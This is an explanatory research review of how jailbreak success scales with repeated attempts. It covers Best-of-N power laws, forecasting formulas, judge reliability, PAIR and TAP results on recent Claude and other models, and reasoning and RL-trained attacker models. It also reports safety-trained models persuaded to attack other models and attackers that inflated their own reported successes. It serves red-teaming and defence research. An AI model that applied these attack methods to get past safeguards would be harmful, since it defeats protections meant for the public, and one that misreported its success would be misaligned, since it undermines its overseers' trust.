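If each attempt at a request independently succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. This shrinks exponentially with N, so the slower power law is surprising. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that individual requests in the Best-of-N data do follow the exponential pattern. The power law appears only in the average over requests, because p varies enormously between them.

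Three imaginary requests with p = 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001 show the effect. The table gives each one's chance of success within N attempts, in percent:

| N | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63 | 1 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 88 |

Each request goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success within a limited range of N, but this range falls at very different values of N for different requests. The mean success rate keeps rising slowly as N grows because there are always harder requests that have not yet succeeded.

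Across many requests, those that have not succeeded after N attempts are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt, p, is below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b, then the share that has not succeeded is proportional to (1/N)^b, or N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this spread of difficulty is sufficient for a power law with exponent b and, under mild conditions, necessary. The same mathematics explains why language models' success at mathematics problems follows a power law in the number of attempts.

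It also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, where the ASR rose faster than any power law. Best-of-N jailbroke that model on every request within the budget, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the rise in the average.

Some requests seem harder across models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each took, and the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. The ranking for the model with circuit breakers correlated less with the others, at 0.3 to 0.5.

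It is less clear why the difficulties are spread this way. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this may be because people design benchmarks to cover a range of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to write about a pattern as neat as a power law. If so, b depends partly on the 159 requests, and the same model could have a different exponent on another set.

### Forecasting from 100 attempts

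If the spread of p determines the curve, a tester can estimate that spread from a small number of attempts and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, this gives

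ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests have p close to zero, so the ASR grows slowly.

Their preferred forecast starts from the ASR measured after n attempts and uses only α:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

With α = 0.4, for example, about 40% of the requests unsolved after 100 attempts remain unsolved after 1,000. An ASR of 70% at N = 100 would therefore rise to 88% at N = 1,000.

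Feng and colleagues tested this on three attacks, two targets and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. It is less accurate because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated p of zero, so its predicted success rate stays at zero for any N. Fitting a distribution to all the requests allows for some of these requests to have a very small chance of success.

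The attacks also improved at very different rates as N increased. ADV-LLM, which uses a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, beat random text augmentation on a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but augmentation overtook it at N = 15. By N = 1,000, augmentation had reached a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A benchmark that allows one attempt per request would have ranked ADV-LLM higher, even though augmentation was more effective for an attacker willing to make 15 or more attempts.

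Jailbreak-R1, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning, was a stronger attack overall than random changes. It reached almost 100% success on GPT-4.1-mini with the same number of attempts.

### Later models

Best-of-N reached a 92.6% success rate against GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, after only 1,000 attempts. There is no sign that this model resisted augmentation better than the models of 2024. OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, resisted somewhat better. Hughes reported 69.2% for o1-mini at N = 3,000, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini. The NeurIPS version of the paper (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) adds that Best-of-N also jailbreaks o1.

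Newer models may be much harder to jailbreak by changing the form of a request. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that static templates were the weakest of four kinds of attack on those two models, although, unlike Best-of-N, static templates don't randomly change the request at each attempt.

### Where the formulas break down

Hughes and Feng use slightly different formulas. Hughes fits a power law to −log(ASR), while Feng fits one to the failure rate, 1 − ASR. The two quantities are nearly equal when the ASR is close to 100%, but at an ASR of 41% they are 0.89 and 0.59. Fitting the failure rate to the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives an exponent of 0.21 instead of 0.28. The predicted ASR at N = 1,000 hardly changes, at 64% instead of 62%, but exponents from the two formulas are not comparable.

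The original data also provide little information about p for any one request, because Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success. A request that succeeded on the third attempt might have a p of 0.5 or of 0.05. This may partly explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' two ways of estimating the exponent, from the curve and from the spread of p, agreed less closely for jailbreaks than for mathematics problems. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by making a fixed number of attempts at each request.

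Researchers also disagree about whether the power law holds at large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled replies repeatedly with and without adversarial text from attacks such as GCG. The attack's failure rate fell as a power law without the adversarial text, but adding the text made it fall much faster on weaker models, and the formula then needed an extra exponential factor. They attribute this to a strong attack giving even the safest request some minimum chance of success.

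Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the failure rate can eventually fall exponentially because the test set is finite. Any finite set has a hardest request, and the exponential fall begins once only that request is left. The three imaginary requests follow the same pattern, and their mean success rate passes 99.99% at N = 1,000,000.

Biroli also doubts that the exponent is constant before that point. In tests on two small open Qwen models, it kept rising with N. He proposed modeling the difficulty of requests with a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than the Beta distribution. When the distributions were fitted to at most 100 augmentations and extrapolated to 10,000, the log-normal estimate of the share of requests still unsolved was off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta estimates were off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. A rising exponent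 would also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low where the attack worked best. But Biroli did not test frontier models, and he mostly added noise to the models' internal representation of the input, which requires white-box access.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead fits a saturating exponential, a curve that levels off. The shape of the curve matters most for requests that have never succeeded. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually jailbreak any request, which would require p to be above zero for every request. Testing can't easily settle this, because even if p is 0.00001, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 attempts will all fail, as they would if p were zero.

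The judge's mistakes also accumulate with N. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, then after 1,000 attempts it will have recorded a false hit for 63% of the requests where no attempt succeeded. Hughes and colleagues removed these false hits by hand, but the search had already stopped at them, so those requests counted as failures even if further attempts would have worked. They say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten.

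Feng and colleagues relied on automatic judges, so their rates may be too high. For augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini, the HarmBench classifier gave a rate of 92.6% and their other judge gave 88.6%. In a blind human check of 500 replies from one of Biroli's Qwen models, 79% of the jailbreaks that the HarmBench classifier flagged were harmful, compared with 14% of those that IBM's Granite Guardian flagged.

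## How success is judged and how recent models hold up

A stricter judge lowers an attack success rate even when the attack and the target stay the same. Before choosing a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human experts. They had three experts label each of 100 prompt-reply pairs and took the majority label as correct. Agreement among the experts was 95%.

| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Harmless replies flagged (%) | Jailbreaks missed (%) |
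|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88 | 16 | 7 |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81 | 11 | 30 |
| List of refusal phrases | 80 | 23 | 16 |
| Llama Guard | 76 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74 | 7 | 51 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, a small older model | 66 | 4 | 74 |

The percentages fit a set of 43 jailbreaks and 57 harmless replies, in which GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9 harmless replies and missed 3 jailbreaks, while Llama Guard wrongly flagged 4 and missed 20. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they most wanted to avoid false positives, and because anyone can download it and repeat the experiment.

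PAIR's original success rates are therefore probably too low, but by less than half, because PAIR keeps searching when the judge misses a jailbreak and may find another. The 7% figure doesn't apply to every kind of reply. PAIR drew 9,000 replies from Claude 2.1, 90 for each of 100 requests, and Llama Guard flagged none of them, so it rarely flags plain refusals.

### Empty and weakened answers

A reply can avoid refusing and still be useless. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, has a judge decide whether a reply refuses (r is 1 if it does, 0 if not) and rate from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The score is

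(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

which runs from 0 to 1. A vague, unconvincing reply scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, had the model Qwen3-30B apply these criteria and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. They ran a small version of PAIR, with at most nine queries per request, on three small open models. ASR in percent:

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
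|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 88 | 96 | 90 |
| Trained classifier | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| StrongREJECT criteria | 8 | 34 | 20 |

The gap was even wider for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by the absence of refusal phrases and 2.7% by the StrongREJECT criteria. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final replies from Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 were just the request translated back into English.

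They also sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times, with no attack. The ASR was 100% when judged by refusal phrases and still 50% under the StrongREJECT criteria. The 50% may include judging errors, because picking the best of 100 replies gives a judge many chances to make a mistake, and nobody had checked this judge against human labels. One judge is also not always stricter than another. The StrongREJECT criteria gave a persuasion attack 52.7%, the highest average of the eight attacks tested, while the trained classifier gave it 6.7%.

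Even when a jailbreak gets a real answer, that answer may be worse than the model's usual work. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured it with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think at length. Performance fell more on reasoning tasks than on recall tasks. The tax therefore offers the least protection on the most capable models, whose harmful answers would be the most useful.

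### PAIR and TAP on Claude models from 2026

Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is the largest of these tests on recent models. It tests three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attackers were open-weight Qwen models with their refusals removed.

Franco tested four kinds of attack. TAP ran for three rounds and kept four prompts per round, allowing about 24 queries per request, compared with 340 in its original configuration. PAIR ran as eight streams of up to 12 steps. One-shot persuasion rewords a request once, without using any reply, and the fixed templates apply encodings, ciphers or stock role-play.

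A scoring model flagged apparent successes during each attack. Five judge models from five companies then reread the flagged replies, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of them agreed. Success rates in percent:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| PAIR (partly run) | 7.7 | 4.7 | – |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | – |

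The template figures are shares of attempts, with six attempts per request. The 80 template jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 could cover at most 1.0% of requests, still far below TAP's rate.

These rates are much lower than those TAP reached on models from 2023 and 2024, but the judging was also much stricter. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the PAIR successes that the scoring model flagged on Opus 4.8. Without the panel, PAIR's success rate there would have been about 49% instead of 7.7%.

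Results also depend on the choice of judges. The study's June version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, used a majority vote of three judges and reported success rates of 11.5% on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Fable 5 for the strongest search. One of those judges had confirmed 99–100% of the replies it saw, so a reply needed only one more vote to count as a success. The five later judges also differed widely, with GPT-6 Astra Pro confirming 66.5% of the flagged replies and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%.

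Attacks had the lowest success rate against Fable 5, however many votes Franco required to count a success. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on that threshold. When one vote is enough, the success rate for TAP and persuasion combined is 10.4% against Opus 4.8 and 9.9% against Fable 5.1. When the panel must be unanimous, the rate is 1.4% against Opus 4.8 and 4.1% against Fable 5.1.

Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from returning empty replies. It gave a non-empty reply to only 56% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the TAP attempts that got a reply, 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the models resist search about equally well once they answer. But the rates in the table better measure what an attacker can get, since an empty reply is useless to them.

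The models were also vulnerable to different kinds of requests. TAP and persuasion together succeeded on 26.7% of the phishing and ransomware requests to Opus 4.8 and almost none of those to the Fable models. On Fable 5.1, they succeeded on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation.

The comparison between versions has a serious weakness, because Franco used a newer Qwen model to attack Fable 5.1 than to attack the other two versions, and for TAP also changed the scoring model that guided the search. A better attacker could explain some of the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but it would not easily explain why TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5% between the same two versions.

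PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, and Franco did not run it on Fable 5.1. The panel never saw jailbreaks that the scoring model had missed, so the true rates may be higher. People checked only small samples of the results. Franco did not test Best-of-N and tried each template only once per request.

### Other recent models

Success rates vary more between companies' models than between these Claude versions. *Diagnose Before You Refine* gave TAP and PAIR only ten queries per request. TAP's success rate was 62% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 15% on a Claude model, while PAIR's was 22% and 2%.

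In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as single techniques that work on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 assembled by experts. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one by random search would cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for the other two models at $14,000 or more.

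Opus 4.8 also had no universal jailbreaks in these tests, although TAP jailbroke it on 8.5% of Franco's requests. These findings are compatible because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Such attacks can find separate prompts that work for some requests even when the model has no universal jailbreak.

### What a stronger attacker changes

Franco's attackers were mid-sized open models, much less capable than their targets. Panfilov and colleagues estimated how much this gap matters. They defined it as

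δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where the scores are fractions correct on MMLU-Pro and logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). For each target, they took the best attack from each attacker model and fitted a straight line between δ and the logit of the ASR. The median line was

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

If attacker and target are equally capable, δ is 0 and the predicted ASR is 31%. If the attacker scores 62% and the target 85%, δ is about −1.25 and the predicted ASR falls to 5%. The same target can therefore become easier to jailbreak after its release, as better open models appear.

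Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than the line predicts, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training. An attacker model's success correlated more strongly with its scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with those in science and mathematics. The researchers suggest that persuasion is the underlying skill, though the correlation does not prove this.

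Panfilov and colleagues also found that a better judge inside the loop did not raise PAIR's success over 25 attempts. They let all the attempts run and scored them afterwards with a separate judge, so a poor judge could not ruin the search by stopping it too early, as had happened with TAP.

Models that reason before they answer need less help to attack other models. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four such models a system prompt and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with harmless messages and escalate. The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs produced a response with the highest harm score.

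Results varied widely between models. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests. Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%, partly because it kept revealing its strategy to the target. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are already out of date.

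When Hagendorff and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, as the attacker on a subset of the requests, only 4 of 900 replies got the top score. They take this as evidence that reasoning is essential. A result from one non-reasoning model is weak evidence for that, and Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, found that such models can be strong attackers if people supply the strategies.

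Kritz and colleagues used safety-trained models as attackers after persuading them to help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a 97.5% attack success rate on GPT-4o, about the same as expert human red teamers achieved. In early runs the attackers also judged their own success, but they reported so many false successes that the researchers used other models as judges instead.

Training can make even a small model a strong attacker, but a well-defended target refuses almost every prompt at first. Those prompts all get a reward of zero, so reinforcement learning has no differences in reward to learn from. In 2025, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, proposed a solution called the propensity bound. It takes harmful answers from a modified target that gives them more readily, then rewards each prompt according to how likely the original target would be to give those answers.

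Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, compared this with a simpler idea, which is to start training on a weakened target and restore its refusals step by step. Their attacker had 9 billion parameters. The table gives its success rate in percent on requests it had not trained on, with one attempt at a time and a strict judge:

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
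|---|---|---|
| Original target only | 7.0 | 56.4 |
| Gradually restored refusals | 44.2 | 54.3 |
| Transluce's propensity bound | 60.0 | 62.8 |

The propensity bound did best here, but it mostly failed when Burzyński and colleagues trained an attacker on a single difficult request. In that test, gradually restoring refusals did better on all twelve combinations of request and target. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that results like these are a problem for forecasts based on general capability, because a benchmark score does not show how much an attacker has practised. But both the propensity bound and gradually restoring refusals require the target's weights to make the easier version.

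Training the attacker can also work against closed models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) studied prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0% on GPT-5.6 Terra. The same attacker reached only 7.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a more robust model it had not trained against.

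In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new white-box attack algorithms. The best of these reached up to 80% success on an open safeguard model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

### Defences against repeated attempts

Classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs give an attacker a second obstacle. Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers, including checks on the model's reasoning and internal activity, so that one layer can catch what another misses. They note that other developers already use such defences in their products. But their leaderboard compares whole systems, so it does not measure how much each layer contributes.

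How much a classifier helps against repeated attempts depends on whether its misses are random. If it catches 95% of harmful replies and misses the rest at random, each attempt is one-twentieth as likely to succeed as before, and an attacker can compensate by making about twenty times as many attempts. If it instead catches every harmful reply to a particular request, further attempts at that request will also fail.

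Llama Guard, a weak filter, barely lowered TAP's success rate on GPT-4. Stronger safeguards have not eliminated jailbreaks either. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute has jailbroken every model it has tested.

Hagendorff and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, adding a fixed instruction to every message that told the target to refuse if the conversation had been moving towards something harmful. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, 5 of 900 prompts (0.6%) drew a top-scoring reply. In the main experiment, which included weaker attackers, the share ranged from 2.3% to 7.9% depending on the type of request. They did not measure how often the instruction made the target refuse harmless requests. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defences on two small models and found that protection varied greatly with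 the model and the attack, and that defences could cause many unnecessary refusals and much slower replies.

Developers can also retrain a model or its classifiers when they learn of a new attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the head of a testing team describes reporting attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and working with them on fixes. Comparisons between versions suggest that fixes can be narrow. The expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but at least as many on the newer model as on the older one in the other four areas. Fable 5.1 likewise improved on child safety under TAP but became much more vulnerable to persuasion.

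Limits on suspicious accounts rely on the series of failed attempts that all these searches produce. Best-of-N may send thousands of versions of one request, so a provider that counts refusals per account should notice it easily. TAP is harder to stop this way because about half of its successes on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round, after at most three prompts, and an attacker can spread longer searches over several accounts.

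An attacker can also avoid refusals by splitting a harmful task into small questions that each look innocent. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue that checking queries one at a time cannot reliably detect this, and they introduce a benchmark for defences that look for patterns across many queries.
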